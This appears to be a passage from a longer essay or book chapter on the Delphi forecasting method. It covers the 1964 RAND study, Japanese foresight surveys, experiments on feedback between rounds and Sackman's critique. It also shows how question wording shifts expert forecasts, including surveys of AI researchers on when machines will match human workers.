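On average, a median 30 years ahead goes with a range from 20 to 50 years ahead. For an event with a median of 2000, Gordon and Helmer calculated a range from 1988 to 2024. Single items can differ a good deal from this average. The item on hereditary defects also had a median of 2000, but its range ended in 2010.

The pattern is nearly symmetrical in ratios, with the lower quartile at the median distance divided by 1.5 and the upper quartile at the median distance multiplied by about 1.7. Dalkey's students' estimates of the number of telephones in Africa had shown a similar pattern. The panellists may also have thought in proportions, so that the gap between 10 and 15 years seemed as large to them as the gap between 40 and 60. But planners need to work in years, and a range of 40 to 100 years can hardly guide a budget as one of 4 to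 10 years can, although the ratio is the same.

The space panel was an exception, giving remarkably narrow ranges for events it expected within 15 years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. Such agreement comes from a published plan that everyone has read, and it ends when the plan is abandoned.

The weapons panel showed the reverse effect. It first dated each system twice, once assuming that development would continue as it was and once assuming a crash programme. In the last round the panellists had to give a single date, so they had to guess whether there would be a crash programme. Their forecasts became about 30% less precise than those that had assumed no change. Much of the spread in an ordinary technology forecast may likewise reflect disagreement about what governments will fund.

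### What its organisers would have changed

Gordon and Helmer devoted several pages to the defects of their procedure. The most serious one for measuring the effect of feedback is the time between rounds, because news can also change people's minds, and comparing the rounds doesn't separate the two effects. The war panel gave its probabilities of a major war in June 1963 and again in January 1964. The ten-year median was 10% both times, but the range as a whole moved down. Nobody who answered both times raised their ten-year figure, and the median change was a cut of a fifth. The organisers thought that events in those seven months had made people more hopeful.

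They thought better organisation, and perhaps leaving out overseas respondents, could cut the interval to a month. Shorter gaps might also keep more people on the panel. Membership had fluctuated so much that they thought comparing the population panel's first and last answers was not very meaningful. They suggested some form of contract with participants.

Another defect was that panellists answered questions well outside their own fields. One remedy was to let them leave blanks, but Gordon and Helmer preferred to have them answer everything and rate their competence on each item, as in Brown's four-round scheme. They also considered the objection that medians and quartiles give little weight to a lone forecaster with an extreme view, who may turn out to be right. In principle the method protects such a person, because the others must consider the reasons for the view before rejecting it.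 Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons or let the panel criticise them properly, and that they should have done so even if that required another round.

One panellist objected that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. If people hear that war is likely, they may take precautions that make it less likely. Gordon and Helmer answered by defining a consistent forecast. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of the event once everyone knows that the panel has announced a probability of *x*. The forecast is consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*.

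Suppose the risk of war is 30% if nobody announces a forecast, and each point of announced risk lowers the actual risk by half a point. Announcing a risk of *x* then makes the actual risk *f*(*x*) = 0.30 − 0.5*x*. Announcing 30% would lower the risk to 15% and make the forecast wrong, while announcing 20% would lower it to exactly 20%. If *f* has no jumps, *f*(*x*) must equal *x* somewhere, so a panellist can always give an honest forecast that stays correct once announced. But a panellist who wants precautions may still dishonestly announce 40%, a temptation Gordon and Helmer acknowledged.

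### National surveys in Japan

Companies took up the method quickly, often in looser forms. The American engineering firm TRW asked 27 of its technologists to list technical events likely within 20 years. It then sent the combined list back for each technologist to edit in their own field. Brown reports that this produced about 400 events with predicted dates.

The largest regular user has been the Japanese government, which has surveyed experts about future science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy runs the surveys. For *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), committees with 74 experts in all wrote 702 topics in seven fields, and 5,352 people responded between February and June 2019. They answered questions about each topic's importance, Japan's international standing in it, when it would come about and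 what policies would help.

The Japanese questionnaire separates two dates that the 1964 study often combined. The first is scientific and technological realisation, when the technical conditions exist, and the second is social realisation, when people can use the result as a product or service. For cheap electric car batteries that never need replacing, the forecasts were 2029 and 2032. A topic in pure science, such as why the universe contains more matter than antimatter, has only the first date, in this case 2033.

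The respondents expected about 90% of the topics to be in use by 2035, although the survey looked as far ahead as 2050. Such optimism is likely because the committees listed developments that they already expected by 2050 and considered vital, so the respondents had few unrealistic topics to reject. The 1964 panels, by contrast, had to estimate dates for telepathy and the control of gravity.

The twelfth survey had about 836 topics in eight fields and looked ahead to 2055. The call for respondents, NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), scheduled the first round for 20 June to 31 July 2024 and the second for August and September. Both rounds used the same questions, and only people who had answered the first could take part in the second. This design avoids the long gaps between rounds and the late newcomers that were problems in 1964. People can still drop out, and if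 those with unusual views are more likely to do so, the answers will converge even if nobody changes their mind.

Because committees write the topics, the panel no longer has an open first round in which to suggest its own. Part of that work now takes place before the survey. In a conference paper, *第12回科学技術予測調査* (2025), Yutaro Kurogi of NISTEP describes a programme that ran from 2022 to 2024, beginning with a search for early signs of change, followed by workshops on desirable futures, the Delphi survey and a set of scenarios. For the search, NISTEP drew on three earlier surveys of its network of experts, which had collected more than 2,300 suggestions. In the later of these surveys, the experts listed technologies they expected to succeed separately from those that might never work but would matter greatly if they did. NISTEP published the Delphi results in May 2025.

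### Real-time Delphi

In 1968 Brown expected that within a few years each panellist would have a console connected to a computer, which would calculate the group's answer and send it back. RAND was already running small experiments of this kind. In 1972 Murray Turoff, an American researcher, reported on a Delphi conference held by computer, in which anonymous participants could log in from different places whenever they liked. Computer-based Delphi spread slowly until the web made it cheap to run. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA wanted a faster way to collect judgements in tactical situations and funded a small software company to work on one. Two years later the company's head, Adam Pease, and Theodore Gordon, who had run the 1964 study with Helmer, published the method now known as real-time Delphi.

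A real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. The questionnaire stays online for a set period, and panellists can visit as often as they want. After answering a question, they immediately see the group's median, its interquartile range and the number of people who have answered. They can also open a window with the others' reasons. The software flags an answer that lies far from the group's and prompts the panellist to explain it. Panellists can then revise the answer or add a reason, and the group's figures update at once. When the organisers have enough answers, they close the questionnaire. A small group with laptops in one room can finish in about 20 minutes.

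The real-time form removes the two-month gaps, but it also changes the feedback. In a survey with rounds, all panellists see the same summary of a complete set of answers. In the real-time form, someone who logs in on the first day may see the median of four answers, and someone on the last day the median of forty, many of them already revised. The first few answers can therefore influence everybody who arrives later, and those who answered early miss the later arguments unless they come back. Heiko von der Gracht, who built another platform of this kind, and his colleagues compared the two formats and found similar results.

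## Whether feedback between rounds improves the forecast

Panellists in a Delphi study give their first answers before they know what the others think, so the first-round median is a simple average that can serve as a benchmark for the later rounds. If the last-round median is no closer to the truth, the organisers could have stopped after one questionnaire. This had become a practical question by the late 1960s, when Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies had recently finished, were under way or were being planned.

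### Dalkey's experiments with students

Dalkey's groups of 11 to 30 students usually answered 20 almanac questions. The students answered alone, saw the group's median and quartiles for each question, and answered again. They could not look anything up, so any improvement had to come from what the group already knew.

After feedback, the group's median was more accurate on 89 questions, unchanged on 80 and less accurate on 51. Of the medians that changed, 64% improved. If medians had been equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of a result this lopsided would have been less than 1%. Each of the eleven groups improved on at least as many questions as it got worse on.

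But the improvement was small. RAND measured a group's error as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its median to the true answer, ignoring the sign. According to Dalkey and Brown, the average error of the 1968 control groups fell from 1.04 to 1.00, so the typical median was off by a factor of about 2.8 before feedback and 2.7 after it.

People might improve their estimates by reconsidering them, even without feedback. Dalkey tested this by asking two groups to answer the same questions again, one after a day and the other after half an hour, without telling them anything about the first answers. In a separate experiment, he let people discuss the questions in twos and threes after one round of feedback.

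| What came between the two answers | Median more accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback of median and quartiles (eleven groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Discussion in twos and threes | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Waiting did not help either group. Both then answered a third time, now with feedback. Only the group that had waited half an hour improved, gaining on 9 questions and losing on 5, although Dalkey wrote that both did. The other group gained on 6 and lost on 6.

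Dalkey also compared questionnaires directly with discussion. Ten graduate students who were summer consultants at RAND formed two groups of five. Each group discussed ten questions and answered the other ten by anonymous questionnaire, in four rounds. The discussions were more orderly than most committee meetings, with each group picking a leader by lot, listing everything relevant they knew, making several estimates by different routes and then trying to agree on one. The questionnaires were more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and the discussions on 7. If the two methods were equally good, the questionnaires would do at least this well about 13% of the time, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that they are better.

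Campbell's doctoral study of 16 economic indices had a similar result. His Delphi groups forecast 13 of them more accurately than groups that could work however they liked, and 2 less accurately. He then had each group meet to discuss four or five of the indices. The Delphi groups' answers got worse on 7 of 9, while the other groups' answers improved on 6 of 9. Dalkey cautiously concluded that discussion had shown no advantage over averaging.

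### Holdouts and swingers

Feedback does not obviously improve a median, because the median stays the same if everyone moves toward it. It changes only if some people cross it. To see who was moving, Dalkey divided each question's respondents into holdouts, who kept their first estimate, and swingers, who changed it.

Students whose answers lay further from the median were more likely to change them, so the holdouts were mostly people already near the median. The holdouts' first estimates were also more accurate than those of the swingers or the group as a whole. This difference in accuracy is enough to move the group's mean toward the true answer. Suppose the true answer is 100, and half the group are holdouts whose estimates average 110. The other half are swingers who average 170, so the group's mean is 140. If the swingers move halfway to 140, their average falls to 155 and the group's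 mean falls to 132.5.

This process can bring the group closer to its holdouts but never past them. Yet Dalkey found that the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts in 94 cases in the first round and 125 in the second, so something besides convergence was at work. He also found that among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He described two forces, a strong pull from the median and a weak one from the true answer. He guessed that people do not use everything they know in their first estimate, and that feedback somehow brings out the rest.

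Becker, Brackbill and Centola found the same condition half a century later in their networks, where the mean improved if the more accurate people revised less. Gene Rowe and George Wright report in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that the more accurate panellists in their own 1996 experiment also changed their estimates less, and the group's average moved towards theirs. They also consider a rival theory, that the most confident panellists change least, in which case feedback would help only when confidence matches knowledge. A 1975 study by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer found that confident panellists changed less, but Rowe and Wright's experiment found no such link.

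### Agreement grows faster than accuracy

The spread of the students' first answers was a rough guide to how far off their median might be. After feedback the spread was much smaller but the error was almost the same, so for a given spread, the second-round medians were further from the truth than the first-round ones. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much, and that agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when feedback has produced it. He wanted to try telling each person only their percentile in the group, which would warn people that their answers were far from the others' without giving them a figure to move to.

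In May 1969 Dalkey and Brown repeated the test with short-range predictions, asking 151 students to estimate demographic, economic and political figures that would become known within about six months. RAND was later able to score 32 of the 40 questions against the outcomes. Four groups had answered each question, which gave 128 cases. After feedback the median improved in 45 of them, stayed the same in 69 and got worse in 14. About three quarters of the changes were improvements, compared with 60% for a set of almanac questions.

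The average error again fell by only about 4%, but the ratio of error to spread rose on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8, which means the spread shrank by nearly half. Anyone who read the spread as a margin of error would have thought the second-round median almost twice as accurate as the first-round median.

The predictions are better evidence for feedback than the almanac questions in one respect. Dalkey and Brown sorted the medians that changed by whether they had started too low or too high. On almanac questions, 78 of the 110 low medians improved, but only 10 of the 38 high ones did. The other 28 high medians got worse, which nearly always means they rose further. The medians therefore rose about as often when they were already too high as when they were too low. Much of the gain on almanac questions may have come from a general upward drift, which helped because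 the students mostly guessed too low. On the predictions, 31 of 41 low medians and 14 of 18 high ones improved, as one would expect if feedback moved people towards the truth. Dalkey and Brown had no explanation for the difference.

### A second round in Japan

When experts forecast decades ahead, researchers can immediately see how a second round changes the answers, but not whether it improves them. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the two rounds of Japan's tenth national survey, which covered 932 topics with dates up to 2050. In September 2014, 4,309 people answered the questionnaire. In October the organisers showed them the results and asked again, and 1,933 (45%) replied.

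Respondents who returned for the next round left unchanged 85% of their dates for technical realisation, 82% of their dates for practical use, and about 95% of their ratings, such as those for importance and international standing. When they changed a date, they usually moved it towards the most common answer. The median date shifted by more than a year on about three topics in ten, usually to a later year and often by two or three years. The interquartile range for technical realisation narrowed on 41% of topics and widened on 9%, while the range for practical use narrowed on 57%.

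Some of the shift to later dates between rounds came from people dropping out rather than changing their minds. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the first-round answers of people who later returned with those of people who did not, before either group had seen any feedback. On more than half of the topics, the two groups' median dates were over a year apart, and the returners tended to expect later dates. The groups answering any one topic were often small, and the difference was statistically significant on only about a tenth of topics. Still, the two groups differed more from each other than the first round differed from the second. Among people who answered both rounds, the shift to later dates was weaker. Their median for technical realisation came later on 16% of topics and earlier on 8%, against 22% and 6% among all respondents.

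Many of the second-round ranges were exactly five years wide, and the expected gap between technical realisation and practical use also tended towards five years. Some of the convergence therefore probably came from respondents moving to round numbers.

Convergence can hide a minority view that turns out to be right. In the 1986 survey, a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, some respondents wrote remarks that pointed to an early breakthrough, but the majority's answers obscured them in the published result. Partly for this reason, the Japanese organisers based their main analysis of the tenth survey on the first round. Yokoo and Koshiba nevertheless thought a second round useful for very uncertain topics, provided that enough people return for it.

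### The count of later studies

Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. Some studies compared Delphi with separate groups whose members never interacted, while others compared the last round with the first.

The count of favourable studies makes the evidence for Delphi look stronger than it is. Of the 12 that Rowe and Wright list in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, only five reported statistically significant gains, and two of those may have used the same data. In five others, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that chance could explain. The remaining two found gains only under some conditions. For example, Parenté and colleagues found in 1984 that repeated rounds improved estimates of when an event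 would happen but not of whether it would.

By contrast, Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that their Delphi groups were less accurate at the end than at the start on seven of eight items, and Boje and Murnighan found the same in 1982 on three of four. One of the ties was a study by Sniezek in which all the panellists had received the same information, so they had little to learn from one another. Based on the overall record, Rowe and Wright recommend Delphi over simple averages, but they add that the gain is sometimes too small to justify the time and expense.

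### What kind of feedback helps

Estimates may improve between rounds for reasons other than the feedback. Boje and Murnighan, and Parenté and colleagues, included control groups that answered repeatedly without seeing anyone else's estimates. These groups did as well as the Delphi groups or better, contrary to what Dalkey had found. The feedback in such experiments was usually a mean or median without arguments, although Boje and Murnighan did pass on some written arguments.

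Dalkey had doubted that arguments would help. In the experiment where the ten graduate students exchanged reasons, their answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. He then ran a controlled test. Students whose second answers lay outside the interquartile range had to explain them, and the whole group read a summary of the explanations before the third round. A control group received only the medians and quartiles. The reasons did not improve accuracy.

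In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, one group of panellists answered again without feedback, another saw means and medians, and a third read the others' reasons without any averages. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts least often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to be improvements. Best had also found, in 1974, that giving panellists both reasons and averages could work better than giving them averages alone.

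The disagreement with Dalkey may come from the questions and from who gave the reasons. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few good reasons to offer, and Dalkey passed on reasons only from people with extreme answers. Rowe and Wright had everyone explain their answers, because two people can give the same figure for quite different reasons. They recommend this only tentatively.

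Giving a panel facts between rounds helps more than giving it reasons. Dalkey pointed out that his extra feedback had always consisted of more opinions, and that hard information might work better. In a later series of RAND experiments, reported by Dalkey and Brown, some groups received one additional fact before the second round. Their average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81, which means a typical median went from being off by a factor of 3.6 to about 2.2. In the control groups, the average error fell from 1.20 to 1.14. One relevant fact cut the error by 37%, several times as much as feedback of the group's own median and quartiles usually did. This result supports including a resource analyst who looks things up for the panel, as in Brown's four-round scheme.

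Experiments on the number of rounds have also given conflicting results. Brockhoff found in 1975 that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while Erffmeyer, Erffmeyer and Lane found in 1986 that it rose until the fourth and then levelled off. Rowe and Wright suggest that three rounds are generally enough.

### Meetings, nominal groups and markets

The record is clearer when Delphi is compared with its usual alternative, a meeting. In Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They count one further study as mixed, in which Brockhoff found Delphi more accurate than discussion on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, though the forecasts may just have been harder.

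Delphi has no consistent advantage over other structured group methods. The most similar is the nominal group technique, in which people write down estimates alone, discuss them face to face and then give final estimates privately. Two studies found it more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference and one found Delphi better. Face-to-face discussion lets people question each other's reasons, but it also lets one person dominate. The choice between the two methods can therefore rest on convenience, and Delphi does not require anyone to travel.

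In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) tested prediction markets against three older methods. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on the outcome, and the price serves as the group's forecast. They recruited 227 people, formed 11 groups for each of the four methods and asked ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Overall, they found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. Participants liked the in-person methods best and the markets least, and found the markets the most difficult.

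With 11 groups per method, only a large difference would have been significant. The groups had about five members each, so the markets were very thin, and the task did not involve knowledge scattered among the members, which markets are supposed to collect. The thesis *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems in which markets and Delphi again did equally well. It also reports that markets seemed most valuable when several members of a group had valid information.

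In *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) also favour Delphi over prediction markets because a Delphi panel gives reasons that a decision-maker can examine, while a market gives only a price. They call Delphi underused but acknowledge that it may lead people to conform.

### Sackman's case against Delphi

The harshest criticism of the method came from RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and judged the method by the standards that the American Psychological Association and two other bodies had set for educational and psychological tests. He concluded that conventional Delphi was "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and that governments and companies should stop using it until experiments had established its worth.

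Sackman's main complaint was that Delphi organisers collected opinions about the future and hardly ever compared them with events. The forecaster Joseph Martino had announced a comparison of early Delphi forecasts with events, but a pool of respondents was to judge which developments had occurred, so it would check opinions against other opinions. Sackman dismissed the almanac experiments as a substitute, arguing that people's ability to estimate settled facts about the past is little evidence that they can foresee complex events.

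Sackman also found almost no evidence that a second panel would give the same answers as the first. Martino had cited a study by McLoughlin in which two groups of experts dated the same 55 developments, and the differences between their medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Martino called this a high degree of consistency. Sackman replied that it left a band of 14 years around each forecast, which is poor for events expected within 20 years. He overstated the width somewhat, because if both panels contributed equally to the differences, the standard deviation for each is 3.54 divided by the square root of 2, or 2.5 years, and the band is about 10 years wide. Even when two panels agree, they may share the same error.

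Sackman thought the panels were suspect. Organisers tended to pick people they knew, rarely described them, and lost many between rounds. Bedford, in the only study of dropouts Sackman could find, reported that they had been more critical of the questionnaire than those who stayed. Articles in *The New Yorker* described an extreme case, a Delphi study meant to settle a safe level of exposure to asbestos. They reported that only one member of its health panel had never received money from the asbestos industry, for consulting or research. Sackman also doubted that experts forecast better than laymen.

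The criticism most relevant to feedback is that answers are not independent after the first round. People then answer knowing what others have said, so their agreement may be what Sackman called "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The usual statistical tests, which assume independent answers, no longer apply.

Sackman recorded his opponents' replies and his answers to them. Some said that Delphi was not a psychological test, so the standards did not apply. This is partly right, because a test measures the person who takes it, whereas a Delphi panel estimates something outside itself, so it matters less whether the organisers publish norms by age and sex. But the standards also require that a procedure agree with what it claims to measure, and no forecasting method can be exempt from that. Others said that Delphi was a tool, and that nobody has to validate a ruler each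 time they use it. Sackman answered that a questionnaire, unlike a ruler, is only as good as the conditions in which people use it.

Later evidence supports him on convergence, as RAND's own experiments already had, and on dropouts. The Japanese comparison found that participants who stay can differ from those who leave. His complaint about validation also held up for a long time. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, still described validation studies as few and often vague about the relevant conditions.

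Sackman's advice to abandon Delphi held up less well. He deliberately did not compare it with alternatives, and a planner who gives it up must still consult people somehow. Experiments since 1974 suggest that replacing it with an ordinary meeting will more often make the forecast worse than better.

### From students to experts

Most of these experiments differ from the expert technology forecasts that made Delphi famous. Rowe and Wright complain that researchers typically test students on artificial tasks with only a median as feedback, and they argue that such a weak version of Delphi is a poor test of the method. Dalkey's students did best with about half a minute per question and slightly worse with one or two minutes, but he warned against applying that result to experts who estimate when a technology will arrive.

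Feedback appears to help more when panellists know the subject. Jolson and Rossow tested panels of computing staff and naval personnel in 1971, and both became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on others. Riggs had students forecast the points difference in college football games, and Delphi helped more with the game they knew more about. Experiments with students may therefore understate how much feedback helps experts.

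For forecasts decades ahead, the bias could run the other way. Dalkey's mechanism works only if some panellists know more than the rest and keep to their answers. A student who has read something about Africa knows more than the rest on the telephone question, but it is far from clear that anybody does when the question is about technology fifty years ahead. The panellists who keep to their answers may then be the most confident, or those who happened to start near the median. In the earlier example, the swingers moved halfway to the group's mean, which lowered the mean from 140 to 132.5. That was an improvement because the true value was 100. If the true value had been 170, the panel would have converged just as much, but its mean would have moved further from the truth.

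## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

In the 1964 study, question wording changed between rounds as well as feedback. The automation panel's second questionnaire asked for the date of "Computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The median answer was 2030, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer suspected that the question was ambiguous and replaced it with one about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median fell to 1995. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median fell to 1990, and the upper quartile fell from 2025 to 2000.

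The forecast moved 40 years closer in about four months, but the two items describe different events. A machine could score 150 on an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth, so a panellist could expect the first in 1990 and the second in 2030 without contradiction. As with the item on personality drugs, feedback and changes in the panel's membership may also have moved the median. Nobody answered the old item again in the later rounds, so the effects of the new wording, the feedback and the turnover cannot be separated.

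To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to split the respondents at random and give each half a different version of the question at the same time. Such experiments show that wording can shift a forecast by decades even when the two versions are logically equivalent.

### Vague items and long ones

When a question is vague, panellists interpret it differently. In 1964, two panels forecast when "weather control" would be achieved. For the science panel, the phrase came to mean affecting a region's weather substantially and at acceptable cost, while for the space panel it meant a highly reliable ability to make certain types of cloud rain. If the organisers had left the phrase undefined, people who agreed about the technology could have given very different dates.

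Unstated conditions also change forecasts. For a few weapons, the weapons panel's single date in the last round was later than both of its earlier dates, one assuming a crash programme and the other not, although it should have fallen between them. Gordon and Helmer thought the panellists had probably assumed in the earlier rounds that somebody would decide to build the weapon. They thought the final question, about when it would actually be ready for use, made the panellists consider that nobody might decide to build it.

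A fuller definition removes some of this ambiguity but makes the item longer. Salancik, Wenger and Helfer varied the length of Delphi items in 1971 and found the most first-round agreement at medium lengths, around 20 to 25 words. Short items were too ambiguous, and long ones overloaded the reader. The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy. Rowe and Wright knew of no other experiment on wording in the Delphi literature.

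The 1964 item on personality drugs fits this finding. It grew from 6 words to 22, and its interquartile range shrank from 66 years to 20. The item on heredity also grew, from "chemical control over heredity" to the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of controlling some hereditary defects by modifying genes. Its range shrank too, but its median moved seven years later, even though the new version described a smaller advance and should have brought the date closer. Gordon and Helmer admitted that rewording had not generally improved agreement. They also thought precision often requires legalistic phrasing, which would put off many respondents.

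Adding a definition can also change what people think they are being asked. In a 1940 survey that Rowe and Wright cite, 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech. Only 22% said yes when the question extended it to letting radicals hold meetings in their community. The longer question is clearer, but the word "radicals" may have led some people to say no. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend definitions without emotive terms.

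### Asking for a year or for a probability

Surveys commonly ask when something will happen in one of two ways. A fixed-year question names a year and asks for the probability that the event will happen by then. A fixed-probability question names a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year by which the event reaches it. Both ask for points on the same curve, the probability that the event has happened by each date, so someone with such a curve in mind would give consistent answers to both.

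Surveys of AI researchers provide the best measurements of the difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the wording of both versions used in a 2019 survey. Some respondents estimated the probability that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 or 50 years, while others estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. "High-level machine intelligence" roughly means machines that can do human work as well as people or better, though the exact definition varies between surveys.

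*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that used the same split. They contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses. Grace later gave the plain medians in a blog post. People asked for the year of even odds typically answered 40 years, while people asked for the probability within 40 years typically answered 30%, when a matching answer would have been 50%.

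*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objected that nobody had tested this difference statistically, and that it was unclear which version was more accurate. There is now little doubt about the direction of the effect, because Grace and colleagues repeated the comparison in a much larger survey in 2023 and again found later forecasts from fixed-year questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). It is still unclear which version is more accurate, because that depends on when the event happens.

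Nobody has established why the answers differ. One plausible reason is that a fixed-probability question presupposes that the event will become likely at some point, so a respondent who doubts this has to write "never" or a very distant year. In a fixed-year question, the same respondent can simply give a low percentage. The figures in the question may also act as anchors, starting points from which people adjust too little. Someone who reads "10 years" might think of the near future, in which little seems likely to change, while someone who reads "90%" might begin by imagining that the event has almost certainly happened.

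The size of the gap is easier to see in dates. Suppose one researcher in 2016 had given both of the typical answers. The fixed-probability answer directly gives a median date of 2056. To get a median from the fixed-year answer, one has to assume a shape for the curve. If the chance of arrival is the same every year for as long as the event has not happened, then

probability within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

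where *m* is the median, in years from now. With a probability of 30% at *t* = 40, 2^(−40/*m*) must equal 0.7, which makes *m* about 78 years. The median date is then 2094, which is 38 years later than the same person's other answer.

Part of that gap depends on the assumed curve. If the probability rises in a straight line instead, a 30% chance within 40 years implies a 50% chance within 67 years, and the median date is 2083. Averaging the two constant-chance curves year by year gives a median of about 55 years, or 2071. Grace and colleagues similarly fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves from both versions of the question, which gave a median of 45 years. A headline date from such a survey therefore depends on the mixture of questions and the curve as well as on what the surveyed researchers believe.

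### Listing the possibilities

People also give different answers when a question lists the ways in which an event could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

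*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

where *s* is the support. Splitting *A* into named parts usually increases its support, because the names remind people of possibilities they had overlooked.

In one experiment, students judged the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%. The true figure was over 90%, so listing the parts improved the estimate. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% when students judged the whole category, but 53% when they judged accident, homicide and other unnatural causes separately and the answers were added up. The true figure was below 10%, so here listing the parts made the estimate worse.

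This effect probably influenced the 1964 war panel. Its first questionnaire listed ways a major war might break out, including inadvertence, the escalation of a political crisis, the escalation of a minor war, and surprise attack. Panellists divided 100% among them and then estimated the probability of war itself. Support theory predicts a higher estimate in this order than if the form had asked about war first. The panel's estimate of a 10% chance of war within ten years may therefore partly reflect the order of the questions.

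Rowe and Wright describe a related 1983 experiment by Wright and Whalley in which most untrained people gave probabilities that added up to 100% when they judged only the chances that an event would or would not happen. As the number of possible outcomes grew, more people's totals exceeded 100%, and by larger amounts.

Wording still affects forecasts when the probabilities must add up to 100%. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people lean towards giving each listed option an equal share, an effect they called partition dependence. They suggested that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Suppose someone privately gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2050 but moves only three quarters of the way from equal shares to that belief. If the options are "by 2050" and "later or never", the equal share is 50%, and the answer is 20%. If the form splits the time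 before 2050 into four periods and keeps "later or never", the equal shares for the four periods total 80%, and the answer for them combined is 27.5%. In Fox and Clemen's experiments, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

The science panel's form in 1964 had boxes for periods of very different lengths, such as 1968 to 1972 and 1997 to 2013. A panellist who had no idea of the date and gave these two boxes the same probability would have implied that the event was four times as likely in any given year around 1970 as in one around 2005. Gordon and Helmer used the boxes to calculate the year by which each panellist gave the event an even chance of happening, so the form's design may have made some breakthroughs look closer than the panellists thought they were.

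### All tasks and all occupations

Grace and colleagues found a far larger gap when they changed the description of the event itself. Most respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The others forecast the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts the machines. The table shows the year by which each combined forecast reached a 50% chance, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

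| Year of survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date when machines can do every occupation should be no later than the date when they can do every task. Yet in all three surveys, the forecast date for occupations was about 70 to 100 years later. By comparison, the forecast date for all tasks moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, a period of rapid progress in AI. The gap is smaller at low probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the forecast probability reached 10% in 2027 for all tasks and in 2037 for all occupations.

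This gap also appears in the plain medians that Grace published for 2016, so averaging did not create it. The median respondent to fixed-probability questions put a 50% chance 40 years away for tasks and 90 years away for occupations. Among those who answered fixed-year questions, the median probability within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations, a thousandfold difference.

The order of the questions may explain much of the difference. Before being asked about all occupations, respondents had estimated when particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated. One exception is enough to keep all occupations from being automatable, and according to support theory, naming particular occupations makes an exception seem more likely. Someone asked about "every task" has no such list in mind and may think of tasks that machines can almost do already.

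Respondents may instead have understood "tasks" more narrowly than the definition intended, as separate exercises like those researchers use to test AI systems. An occupation also involves deciding which task to do next and handling the unexpected. If so, their forecasts did not contradict each other, because they were about two different events. The surveys cannot separate this explanation from the effect of naming jobs, because they always included a list of jobs with the occupation question.

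Other changes to the definition seem to matter much less. Most respondents to the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* estimated when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. That is easier than doing every task, but the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same year as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Respondents apparently reacted more to the general idea of the question than to its exact threshold.

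### Ranges, single figures and anchors

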